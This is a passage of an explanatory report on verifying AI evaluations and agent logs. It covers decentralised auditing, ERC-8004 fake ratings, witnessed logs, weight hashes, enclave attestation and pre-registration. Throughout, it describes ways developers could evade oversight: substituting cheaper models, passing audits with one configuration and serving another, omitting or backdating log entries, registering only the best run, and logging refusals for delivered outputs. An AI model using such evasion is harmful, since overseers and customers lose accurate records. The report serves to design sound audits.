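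Fifteen doctoral students also took part in a test on ten school mathematics problems. TRUST scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.77 for the humans alone. Versions that cut the traces at random or into fixed lengths scored 0.40. Much of the gain seems to come from careful splitting, and a single audit firm could split traces the same way without tokens or a blockchain.

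In Huang and colleagues' 2026 paper, making AI agents obtain approval before sensitive actions cut harmful actions from 8.2% to 0.4% and added about a third of a second of delay. They compared this with agents that had no check, so the result does not show whether a network of strangers does better than one company running the same check.

### What the guarantees assume

Start with a segment that really is sound and goes to five human auditors. Huang and colleagues assume that a tenth of human auditors are malicious and that the rest err 30% of the time, so each vote is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With five equal votes, the 66% threshold requires four. The chance of getting them is:

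5 × 0.63^4 × 0.37 + 0.63^5 ≈ 0.39

The paper reports 84.7% for this case, but its own formula gives 39%. Much larger panels would not help, because on average only 63% of the votes would be right, below the 66% threshold. At these error rates, the human tier would reject most of the sound work it reviewed.

The calculation also treats the auditors' errors as independent. The 2026 paper concedes that language models may make the same mistakes and suggests drawing auditors from different model families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of that kind. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. The average correlation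 between their errors was 0.391, which gives:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. Comparing sentences is a different task from auditing a trace, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it offers little support for model diversity as a remedy.

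A related weakness is that auditors are paid for agreeing with the panel, so a doctor who spots an error that the others missed risks a fine. An auditor can also earn more by approving everything unread. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of segments are sound. At 85%, and if the panel is usually right, such an auditor earns 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 0.5 × 8 = 4.5 per segment, 1.5 times as much as the honest auditor above. Huang and colleagues propose catching these auditors by planting segments with known errors. That could work, but somebody would have to write those segments and keep them secret, and everyone else would have to trust that person.

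Finally, honest participants have to hold most of the staked money, because TRUST uses stake both to select auditors and to weight their votes. If one member of a panel holds 35% of its stake, the other members' 65% is not enough to pass anything without that member. Huang and colleagues expect that well-funded participants may come to dominate, so they propose a maximum stake. A cap works only if the system can tell when ten accounts belong to one person.

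### Fake agents and fake reviews under ERC-8004

ERC-8004, live since January 2026, is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible chains, and nobody checks who is behind an account. An Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number, a Reputation Registry stores ratings from clients, and a Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work. As in anchoring, the chain holds mostly hashes and links, and the larger files are stored elsewhere.

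Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three chains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The ratings were worse:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
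| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

All the ratings on BNB Smart Chain came from 76 accounts. The contract bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a new account and use it to rate them. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove a single owner, since one exchange may fund many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks automated.

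One top rating was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. On Base, that rating cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. Ratings have almost no upper or lower limit, so one can also ruin a good average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

The ERC-8004 specification does warn against averaging all ratings, and it leaves the filtering of reviewers to outside services. Xiong and colleagues reply that those services do not yet exist, and they found no Validation Registry in operation on the three chains. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) traces the underlying problem to identity, because ERC-8004 gives an agent a lasting number but does not tie the agent to a person or company with something to lose. Xiong and colleagues would require each rating to refer to a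 real payment or task and cap the influence of each funding source. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting how much trust honest agents extend to any group of accounts, so that adding fake accounts to the group gains nothing.

The blockchains worked as designed throughout and preserved the false ratings unaltered. A log of AI evaluations that accepted entries only from known laboratories would avoid most of this trouble, but someone would have to decide which laboratories to admit.

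### When is a shared ledger worth having?

Wüst and Gervais, in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, offer a flowchart for this decision, which Gerard (2018) restates in words in *Do you need a Blockchain? Probably less than Wüst and Gervais think you do*. A blockchain is unnecessary if there is nothing to store, if only one party writes, or if the writers can use a trusted third party that is always online. For AI evaluations within one country, the regulator could be that third party, so a blockchain would be unnecessary. If developers or foreign buyers do not trust the regulator, the flowchart leads to a public ledger run by approved operators, because the writers are known, they do not all trust one another, and the public wants to check the result.

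Gerard thinks the chart is still too favourable to blockchains. The case of AI records supports that view, because the chart leaves out the witnessed log, which has a single operator but doesn't require anyone to trust that operator not to rewrite it. Arcieri similarly points out in *On the dangers of a blockchain monoculture* that the public logs of website certificates have many of the Bitcoin blockchain's properties without being a blockchain.

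Sceptics also doubt that blockchains remove central control. Route Fifty's *NIST examines blockchain misconceptions* (2018) reports that the US standards institute NIST listed "no one is in control" as a misconception in the draft of its 2018 blockchain overview. In a permissioned ledger, somebody decides who can join. If frontier developers chose all seven operators, outsiders would have little reason to believe that at most two would be dishonest.

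The best argument for a blockchain is that the operator of a database or log might refuse a report. CoinDesk's *Don't Use a Blockchain Unless You Really Need One* (2018) argues that a blockchain's inefficiency is justified only where users need protection from censorship. A government might order its regulator to drop an embarrassing report, or a developer might threaten a small log operator with a lawsuit. Even then, the laboratory would not need to put its whole archive on a blockchain. It could post the hash of the rejected report to Ethereum itself without any log operator's permission, for about five cents if the price were the same as for a rating. The hash would show that the report existed by that date, but not that the laboratory had submitted it.

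A permissioned ledger makes more sense where records can conflict and no single operator is acceptable to everyone, such as when rival states share a computing allowance. For evaluation reports and framework versions, a regulator could keep its database and publish witnessed checkpoints. The regulator would still be responsible for mistakes, but its staff could no longer edit an old entry unnoticed. While few witnesses run in production, hourly anchoring would be a cheap supplement, as long as someone checks each anchor against the previous one.

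## How can a record prove which model was tested or run?

A witnessed log can preserve a laboratory's report for years, but a hospital reading the report also needs to know whether the model it pays for is the one the laboratory tested. If the report identifies the model only by product name, the developer can serve a different model under that name without changing the record.

### What a hash of the weights covers

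A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers store the weights in ordinary files, which SHA-256 can hash like any others. To run, the model also needs configuration files that describe its structure and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the short units (tokens) that the model processes. Swapping the tokenizer would change the model's answers without changing the hash of its weights.

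*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers the whole bundle. The signer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature. Signers can use their own keys or a certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a procedure in which the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. In that procedure, the signature and certificate both go into a transparency log, where the company can look for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name.

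This works for models whose files anyone can download. A hospital that uses a closed model through an API, the interface through which its software sends prompts to the developer's servers, never receives the files, so it has nothing to hash and can identify the model only by name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a provider's ordinary operations can change what customers receive under that name, even when the provider believes it has served the same model throughout.

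A model's hash can also change when its behaviour barely does. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model costs less to run, and the quantised version has a new hash. Conversely, an operator can change a model's behaviour without changing its hash by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. An identity record therefore needs to cover more than the weights. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

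### Identifying a model from its answers

Outsiders can try to identify the model behind an API from its answers. One tool, LLMmap, uses eight carefully chosen questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*.

Substitution is harder to detect if the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any randomness setting. In a trial on 143,955 responses, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a provider replaced 10% of the answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. A positive result would help decide whom to investigate, but it is weak evidence for a fine. The method also requires calculating how likely the advertised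 model was to write each answer, which is difficult for an outsider without a copy of that model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 unofficial resellers of access to well-known models and found undisclosed substitutions. It cautions that a close enough imitation could pass both of its tests, so a pass shows "absence of evidence of substitution rather than proof of authenticity".

### Hardware attestation, step by step

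Stronger evidence can come from the processor. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner. The processor can also sign a statement, called a hardware attestation, about which software is running in the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. For example, a hospital might want to check a developer's enclave before sending it patient notes.

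1. **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. These hashes are called measurements.
2. **Signed report.** The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip then signs a report containing the measurements, the new public key and a random number that the hospital has just supplied. It signs with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The random number shows that the report is new.
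3. **Comparison with expected values.** The hospital's software checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with the values it expects. It can get those values by compiling the published source code, provided that everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Without such reproducible builds, the hospital would know that the software was fixed but not what it did.
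4. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the notes so that only this enclave can read them. The developer can protect its weights in the same way, by having a key server release the decryption key only to an enclave with the right measurements. Google Cloud gives a key management system as an example of a relying party for its attestation service.

None of these steps identifies the model unless the enclave also measures the weights. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that not all deployments do so. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an efficient method in which the enclave hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses the hash. A new hardware attestation for every answer would be slow, so the chip attests a signing key once, and the enclave signs later statements with it. Each statement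 links the model's hash to the system prompt, the input and the output.

Few customers can ask for such a statement today. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large AI model services, offers API users attested inference (inference means running a trained model). The paper estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement for it within two to three years, because the underlying hardware is already in commercial use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that attestation on AI chips still needs research before regulators can depend on it.

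### Running a benchmark in an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that links a test result to the model a customer later uses. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh enclave, then send it encrypted material: the weights from one, the test code and questions from the other. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement with three parts:

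H(model), H(test code and questions), result

The statement goes into a transparency log. When the developer offers the model to customers, a second enclave looks up that entry and loads the weights only if their hash matches. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If a hospital received a dangerous answer, it could give that signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

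The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They repeated the test without an enclave on the same number of CPU cores, and again on a GPU.

| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
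|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Inference in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same CPU inference without one, mainly because it needed a larger machine. CPU inference without an enclave cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. Inference in the enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference, mostly because it ran on CPUs.

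Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to quantise the model for the CPU runs, which helps to explain the lower accuracy. In their design, an enclave can quantise a model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the full and quantised versions. A developer could then deploy the full model and cite an audit of the quantised one. The statement would prove that the quantised model was derived from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In this experiment, the quantised model in the enclave scored 7.5 points below the full model on the GPU, so a buyer should not treat the audited score as the deployed model's score.

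Some newer GPUs have their own enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Trask and colleagues cite a much lower overhead of under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and they do not report their own measurement.

### The double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had tested a Google model in a GPU enclave. Normally, evaluators have to send their questions to the developer, which might then train on them, by accident or on purpose, and inflate later scores. Otherwise, the developer has to hand over its weights, which are worth a great deal of money. In the pilot, AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent AI audits, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite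 without revealing their questions to Google or gaining access to the model's weights.

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had used the same software, PySyft, from the non-profit OpenMined, in a 2024 trial. They ran GPT-2, a public model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that the model and data were public, so the trial protected no real secrets.

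The 2026 pilot used one NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google Cloud. In Trask and colleagues' general procedure, one side launches the enclave and gains only the ability to switch it off. Each side checks the attestation, uploads its material and reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.

Code review is difficult when the code contains trade secrets. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code will not leak its questions, without learning how the model works.

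AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed. They came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. The Singapore institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

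The technical report contains no scores and does not give the number of questions, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not about the model's safety. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge several gaps in the protection:

- Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. It accepted the arrangement anyway.
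- Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The last gap matters most for decentralisation. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here, Google owned the model and the cloud, and ran the service that checked the enclave. If AVERI relied only on that service, Google alone could in principle have approved an enclave that should have failed. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* describes an alternative in which Intel's attestation service checks the enclave. Evaluators already have to trust Intel because it made the CPU, so using its service would not add another party to trust.

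Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort in running the pilot, and that computing costs were a smaller obstacle. They name enclaves that span many GPUs as the next step, because larger models will need them.

The pilot also does not resolve the hospital's question. Trask and colleagues do not describe a public hash of the weights, and customers who use Gemini through Google's API get no attestation to check against such a hash. They still have to take Google's word that they are using the model AVERI tested.

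### Private Cloud Compute, a system already in service

Apple has linked attestation to a public log on a large scale since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute system handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the measurements of every production version of the server software in an append-only log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that the server's attested measurements match a version in the log, and it encrypts the request only for servers that pass. A properly working device would therefore send no data to a server running an unlogged version.

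Apple also publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry so that researchers can inspect it. The hash is public from the start, but a harmful version could run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel and NVIDIA chips. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that the two companies built an open-source software layer for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so one vendor's stolen key would not be enough to fake an approved server. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed the transparency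 log of Google's comparable system, Private AI Compute.

The most useful feature for AI oversight is that the device checks automatically and stops if the check fails. A hospital's software could check a log of audited models in the same way. But Apple alone decides which software its devices accept, and its promise to publish refers to code. A regulator would also want the weights in the log, since a developer can replace them without changing any code.

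### Trust in chips and configuration

WhatsApp uses enclaves for AI features such as message summaries, so that its owner, Meta, cannot read the messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the system before launch, eight of them high-severity. Some of the most serious concerned data that the system loaded without measuring it, including configuration files. A malicious insider could have changed how the software behaved, and the attestation would still have passed. The system also relied on the firmware's own report of which security updates it had, and an attacker could have reused an old attestation report. Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and explained why it left the other eight, which were all minor.

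An AI audit could fail in the same way. If a developer's enclave measured the weights and code but loaded the system prompt or safety filters afterwards, the developer could pass the audit with one configuration and serve customers with another, because both would have the same attestation.

Physical access is a more basic problem. Researchers have published physical attacks on AMD and Intel enclaves, and Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced ones. Cloud customers may accept this risk because a cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines. In AI oversight, the company holding the machines may be the one under examination, which would give it a strong motive to attack them and years of access. It might then be able to cheat without the chip manufacturer's help.

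Apple's defence is to inspect the hardware. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server and fitting a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young also examined Apple's account of its controls over server setup, in a report covering May 2025 to April 2026. As in any conventional inspection, outsiders must trust the people involved. Rival states would find such trust harder, especially if one of them made the chips.

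Another option is to repeat a test on enclaves from different manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. If a regulator accepted a result only when enclaves from three manufacturers agreed, a forger would have to break all three. But each enclave would hold the model's weights and the test questions, so breaking any one of them would be enough to steal both.

Enclaves also have ordinary security flaws. Google Cloud's *release notes* announced one in Intel's enclave firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's enclaves in April. Reports signed before a repair still pass the signature check, so a record should include the firmware version to let investigators tell which results came from a vulnerable machine.

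### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value such as a hash that fixes them without revealing them. The developer then runs the model on a prompt and generates a mathematical proof that the answer came from the committed weights. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the weights. A false proof would fail the check even if a cheat had physical access to the machine. Related techniques can reveal one field of a record and hide the rest.

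The obstacle is cost, because the developer has to prove every step of a calculation involving billions of weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) still calls such proofs "prohibitive" compared with enclaves. For example, if proving an answer cost a thousand times as much as producing it on the GPU in Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, 100,000 tokens would cost $120 instead of $0.12. A court might pay that to settle a dispute over a few answers, but no provider could afford it for every customer.

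### Running the model again

A simpler check is to give the same prompt to the same model again and compare the answers. Unfortunately, the answers often differ even when nobody has cheated. Some of this comes from deliberate randomness, which an operator can reproduce by recording the random seed. The rest comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three significant digits:

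(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first line, the computer rounds 1004 down to 1000, twice. In the second, it rounds 1008 up to 1010. A GPU may change the order of its additions depending on how many other users' requests it is processing. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

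The same model can produce substantially different outputs under different hardware and settings. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment that ran models on competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of hardware and settings, with deliberate randomness turned off. Accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. For models that reason before answering, outputs diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

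Engineers can make the additions run in a fixed order. The same paper reports that one such method slows matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, by about 20%, and gives identical results only on one type of GPU. The method in *LLM-42* (2026) instead produces words at normal speed, checks them with a fixed order of calculation, and goes back to correct any that differ.

*DiFR* (2025) explains that a verifier with the same hardware, software and settings can run the model once and check for an exact match. If the set-ups differ, the verifier has to decide statistically whether a discrepancy is small enough to have an innocent cause. *EigenAI* (2026), a design in which independent operators re-run one another's work, requires exact matches because a single differing bit would make an honest operator look dishonest.

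If exact matching works, a verifier needs to repeat only a small sample. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for a fraction p of its answers, and the verifier picks m answers at random. If every substituted answer differs from the real model's, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

If p = 10%, checking 44 answers gives a 99% chance of detection. If p = 1%, the verifier must check 459 answers for the same chance. The provider must have logged its answers, or their hashes, before learning which ones the verifier would pick. The verifier also needs the weights, which a developer will not give to just anyone.

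### Published hashes and escrowed models

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, combined several of these methods in an August 2026 proposal, *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*. Tang complains that outsiders cannot confirm that the system in a developer's safety report is the one they are using, or that the published transcript is complete. "Model 4.5" might be a different model tomorrow than it is today. Releasing the weights would not solve this problem, because nobody could tell whether they were the weights in service.

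Tang proposes that developers:

1. put a hash of each deployed version in the model's identifier, and run the model in a way that others can repeat exactly;
2. carry out the tests for the safety report in an enclave that records full transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation;
3. place an identical copy of the model in escrow, to be made public under conditions set in advance, for example once public models are already more capable in every dangerous area that the developer tracks.

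After the release, anyone could hash the model, repeat the tests and compare the results with the original transcripts. Tang suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could confirm particular outputs before the release.

Publishing the hash would take little effort and be useful immediately, because a customer could see that the identifier had changed since the audit. A developer could still display one hash and run another model, so customers would need attestation or sampling to detect that. The escrow would eventually expose a mismatch between the hash and the model, which would give developers a reason to be honest from the start, but the evidence might arrive years after the harm.

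Whoever holds the escrowed copy would also have to protect weights that criminals and foreign governments want to steal, and would need the authority to release them if the developer objected. The holder would have to keep the original software and some GPUs of the right type, because rounding differences on another setup might keep an honest developer's transcripts from matching years later.

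## How can outsiders tell whether the records are complete and true?

A published hash and an escrowed copy could eventually show which model a laboratory tested, but not whether it reported the result correctly or reported every test. A witnessed log can mislead its readers in four ways even if every signature and proof in it is valid.

| Failure | In an AI evaluation | In an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
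| False statement | A laboratory says it ran 500 questions but ran 300 | An operator logs a $900 payment as $90 |
| Omitted event | A developer never registers the test in which its model helped with a cyberattack | An agent copies a customer file and nobody logs it |
| Late entry | A developer gets a bad result in March and registers it in June, after the release | An operator logs Monday's trade on Friday, once the price has moved |
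| Selective set of true entries | A developer runs a test twenty times and registers the best score | An operator shows an insurer the log of its most careful agent and not those of the other nine |

Selection overlaps with omission, but it can happen without anyone breaking a logging rule, because few rules require an entry for every test run.

### Checking a random sample for false entries

An auditor can pick entries at random and compare each one with the raw data behind it, such as the full transcript of a test. The arithmetic is the same as for catching substituted answers by re-running a sample. With 1% false entries and 300 checks, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

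1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%

The number of checks an auditor needs depends mostly on the share of entries that are false and hardly at all on the size of the log. Three hundred checks work about as well on a billion entries as on a hundred thousand, but if only 0.1% of entries are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance of finding one. A single false entry among a million has a 0.03% chance of landing in a sample of 300, so auditors should also check every entry about a high-stakes event, such as the test that cleared a model for release.

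The operator must publish a checkpoint before the auditor draws the sample, and the auditor must be able to recognise false entries. If checkers catch only 70% of the false entries they examine, a 95% chance of catching at least one falls to 88%. The auditor also needs raw data that the issuer cannot easily alter, because a laboratory that invents a score can invent a transcript to match. A transcript signed inside an enclave is harder to fake.

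### Why sampling the log misses unlogged events

Suppose an agent makes 10,500 payments, and its operator logs 10,000 accurately and leaves out 500. Every entry in the log is true, so checking a sample of 300, or even all 10,000, would not reveal the missing payments. Financial auditors have long known about this problem. The US auditing standard on sampling, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, warns that "confirming recorded receivables cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables".

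To find missing entries, the auditor has to sample from a list that the operator did not write. If the bank supplies its own list of the 10,500 payments, the auditor can pick 300 and look for each one in the log. About 4.8% of the payments are missing from the log, so the sample is almost certain to include at least one of them. This works only for events that the bank recorded.

### Numbering the actions of AI agents

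Several 2026 proposals try to make omissions visible in the log itself. The simplest tools leave the log with the company that runs the agent. Halo-record, an open-source package, records an agent's actions in a hash chain. Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record* that a company holding its own chain can delete a bad day's records and rebuild the rest of the chain. An outside witness would expose the deletion, but not an action the package never recorded.

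*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes stricter rules, built on the log design in RFC 9943. Every "material action" must produce exactly one record. Material actions include payments, contracts, access to regulated data, decisions that affect someone's rights, and hard-to-undo changes to outside systems. The operator signs each record and sends it to an independent custodian, which runs the log. In the April 2026 version, each record carries the next number in that agent's sequence and a hash linking it to the previous record. The custodian must reject a record with the wrong number. If an auditor receives records 41 and 43 but not 42, the operator has to explain the missing record.

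Suppression leaves a gap only if the software that captures the actions drops a record after numbering it. If the software ignores a payment altogether, the next payment becomes number 42 and no gap appears. Emirdag's claim that a gap would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker controlled the software is therefore true only in the first case. Each agent also has its own sequence, so an operator could run a second agent under an identity that it never registers.

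Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, applies a similar idea to refusals. The draft's motivating case is the chatbot Grok, which in January 2026 generated millions of harmful images while, in Kamimura's account, its provider said that moderation was working. Outsiders had no way to check. Under the proposal, the provider must record each request before any safety check begins, and later record exactly one outcome:

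requests = refusals + outputs + errors

If a log shows 1,000 requests, 40 refusals, 950 outputs and 3 errors, seven requests are unaccounted for. They may still be in progress, or the provider may have hidden what happened. An auditor must also match each outcome to a request, because a request with two outcomes would cancel out a request with none in the totals.

If a provider records neither a request nor its outcome, the totals still balance, and Kamimura says this method cannot detect the omission. A provider could also log a refusal when it delivered an image.

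*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) is a broader proposal that covers automated decisions in general, from trading to medical diagnosis. It asks for records of which system made a decision, on what inputs and under whose responsibility. It combines sequence numbers, consistency proofs and outside anchoring, which would expose records that someone altered, reordered or removed after registration. The July 2026 version also says that auditors can prove they have received all records, but this is true only of records that entered the log, not of decisions that nobody recorded. Kamimura's October draft on refusals no longer says that recording requests early "prevents" selective logging, only that it makes some of it detectable.

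None of these proposals is a standard. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists one finished standard, RFC 9943, three working-group drafts and 39 related documents, nearly all individual drafts. About half of the 39 concern AI models or agents. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it. Its standard notice says to cite it only as "work in progress". Kamimura works for the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which is not part of the IETF. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of the refusal format, and no regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted evidence in that format.

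### Evidence that the operator does not control

Outsiders need other sources to find events that never reached the log, such as the other party to a transaction. If an agent orders laboratory supplies, the supplier can sign a receipt that includes the same order number and put it in a different log. A monitor then matches the two records. An order that appears in only one log suggests an omission, and if the amounts or dates differ, at least one record is wrong. Emirdag's record format has a field for outside references such as payment numbers, though operators may leave it empty. Matching fails if the two sides collude, for example because one company owns both. It also cannot reveal missing records of actions that involve no other party, such as an agent reading a confidential file on its operator's server.

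Inspectors can pose as customers and compare their own records of requests with the provider's log. Kamimura's format stores a hash of each prompt, so an inspector could send a prompt with unique wording, hash it, and look for the matching entry. If a provider failed to log a random 5% of requests, an inspector who sent 60 test prompts would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. The inspector's accounts would have to look ordinary, because a provider that recognised them could log their requests and skip other people's.

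An inspector inside a data centre can compare the log with billing records, network traffic and the list of machines in use. These checks cover purely internal activity, but only at sites a law or contract opens to inspection. A whistleblower may know of a test that the developer never registered. But employees often see only their own team's work, and may lose their jobs for speaking up. An allegation is easier to check if the employee has kept a transcript or can name the exact model version.

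The amount of checking that oversight needs depends on how far the operator can be expected to cooperate. *Beyond Training* rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control running AI models. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but they count as ready only if the operator cooperates. It rated none adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

### Dating the event as well as the entry

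A receipt dates the record, which may have been made long after the event it describes. Emirdag tries to limit this delay by requiring operators to submit each record within 300 seconds of capturing it, but the rule doesn't limit the time between the action and its capture. An operator could capture Monday's trade on Friday and submit it five minutes later. If the record gives Monday as the trade date, an auditor can see the delay. If it gives Friday, the auditor needs the stock exchange's record to find the true date.

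The hash chain fixes the order in which the operator completed the records, but not the order of the trades.

For evaluations, a developer could register each planned test with a deadline for publishing the result. If the deadline passed without a result, anyone reading the log would notice. The developer could still keep a test secret by never registering it.

### Registering the criteria before the test

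Registering plans also helps against selection. Imagine a model so unsafe that it has only a 10% chance of passing a test on any one run. If the developer runs the test twenty times, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A developer could run a test twenty times and register only one passing run. The entry would be true, but the record would be incomplete. Pre-registration means recording the test plan and the pass mark before the results exist, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. If the plan specified a single run and the other nineteen later came to light, it would be clear that the developer had departed from the plan. Pre-registration would also stop the developer from lowering the pass mark afterwards.

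The open-source tool falsify lets an evaluator fix the terms of a test before running it, using a file format called PRML. The evaluator writes down the measure, the pass mark, a hash of the dataset and the random seed. The software hashes the file, and an independent timestamping service can date the hash. The evaluator can also enter the hash in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. An example in falsify-inspect's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* requires a model to refuse at least 95% of 500 harmful requests. Changing 95% to 90% afterwards would change the file's hash.

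In October 2026, the project registered six pass marks for a test of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text, before the main run. It then published all the outputs. Eight of the twelve outcomes met the marks. Because the project had registered the marks in advance, readers can tell that nobody changed them to turn the other four outcomes into passes.

The timestamp records when the criteria were registered, but not when the test was run, according to falsify's documentation. A developer could run the test in private, see a score of 91%, and only then register a pass mark of 90%. Choosing the test questions with a public random number released after registration would partly fix this. The developer could not have run that exact selection beforehand, but could have practised on the pool the questions came from.

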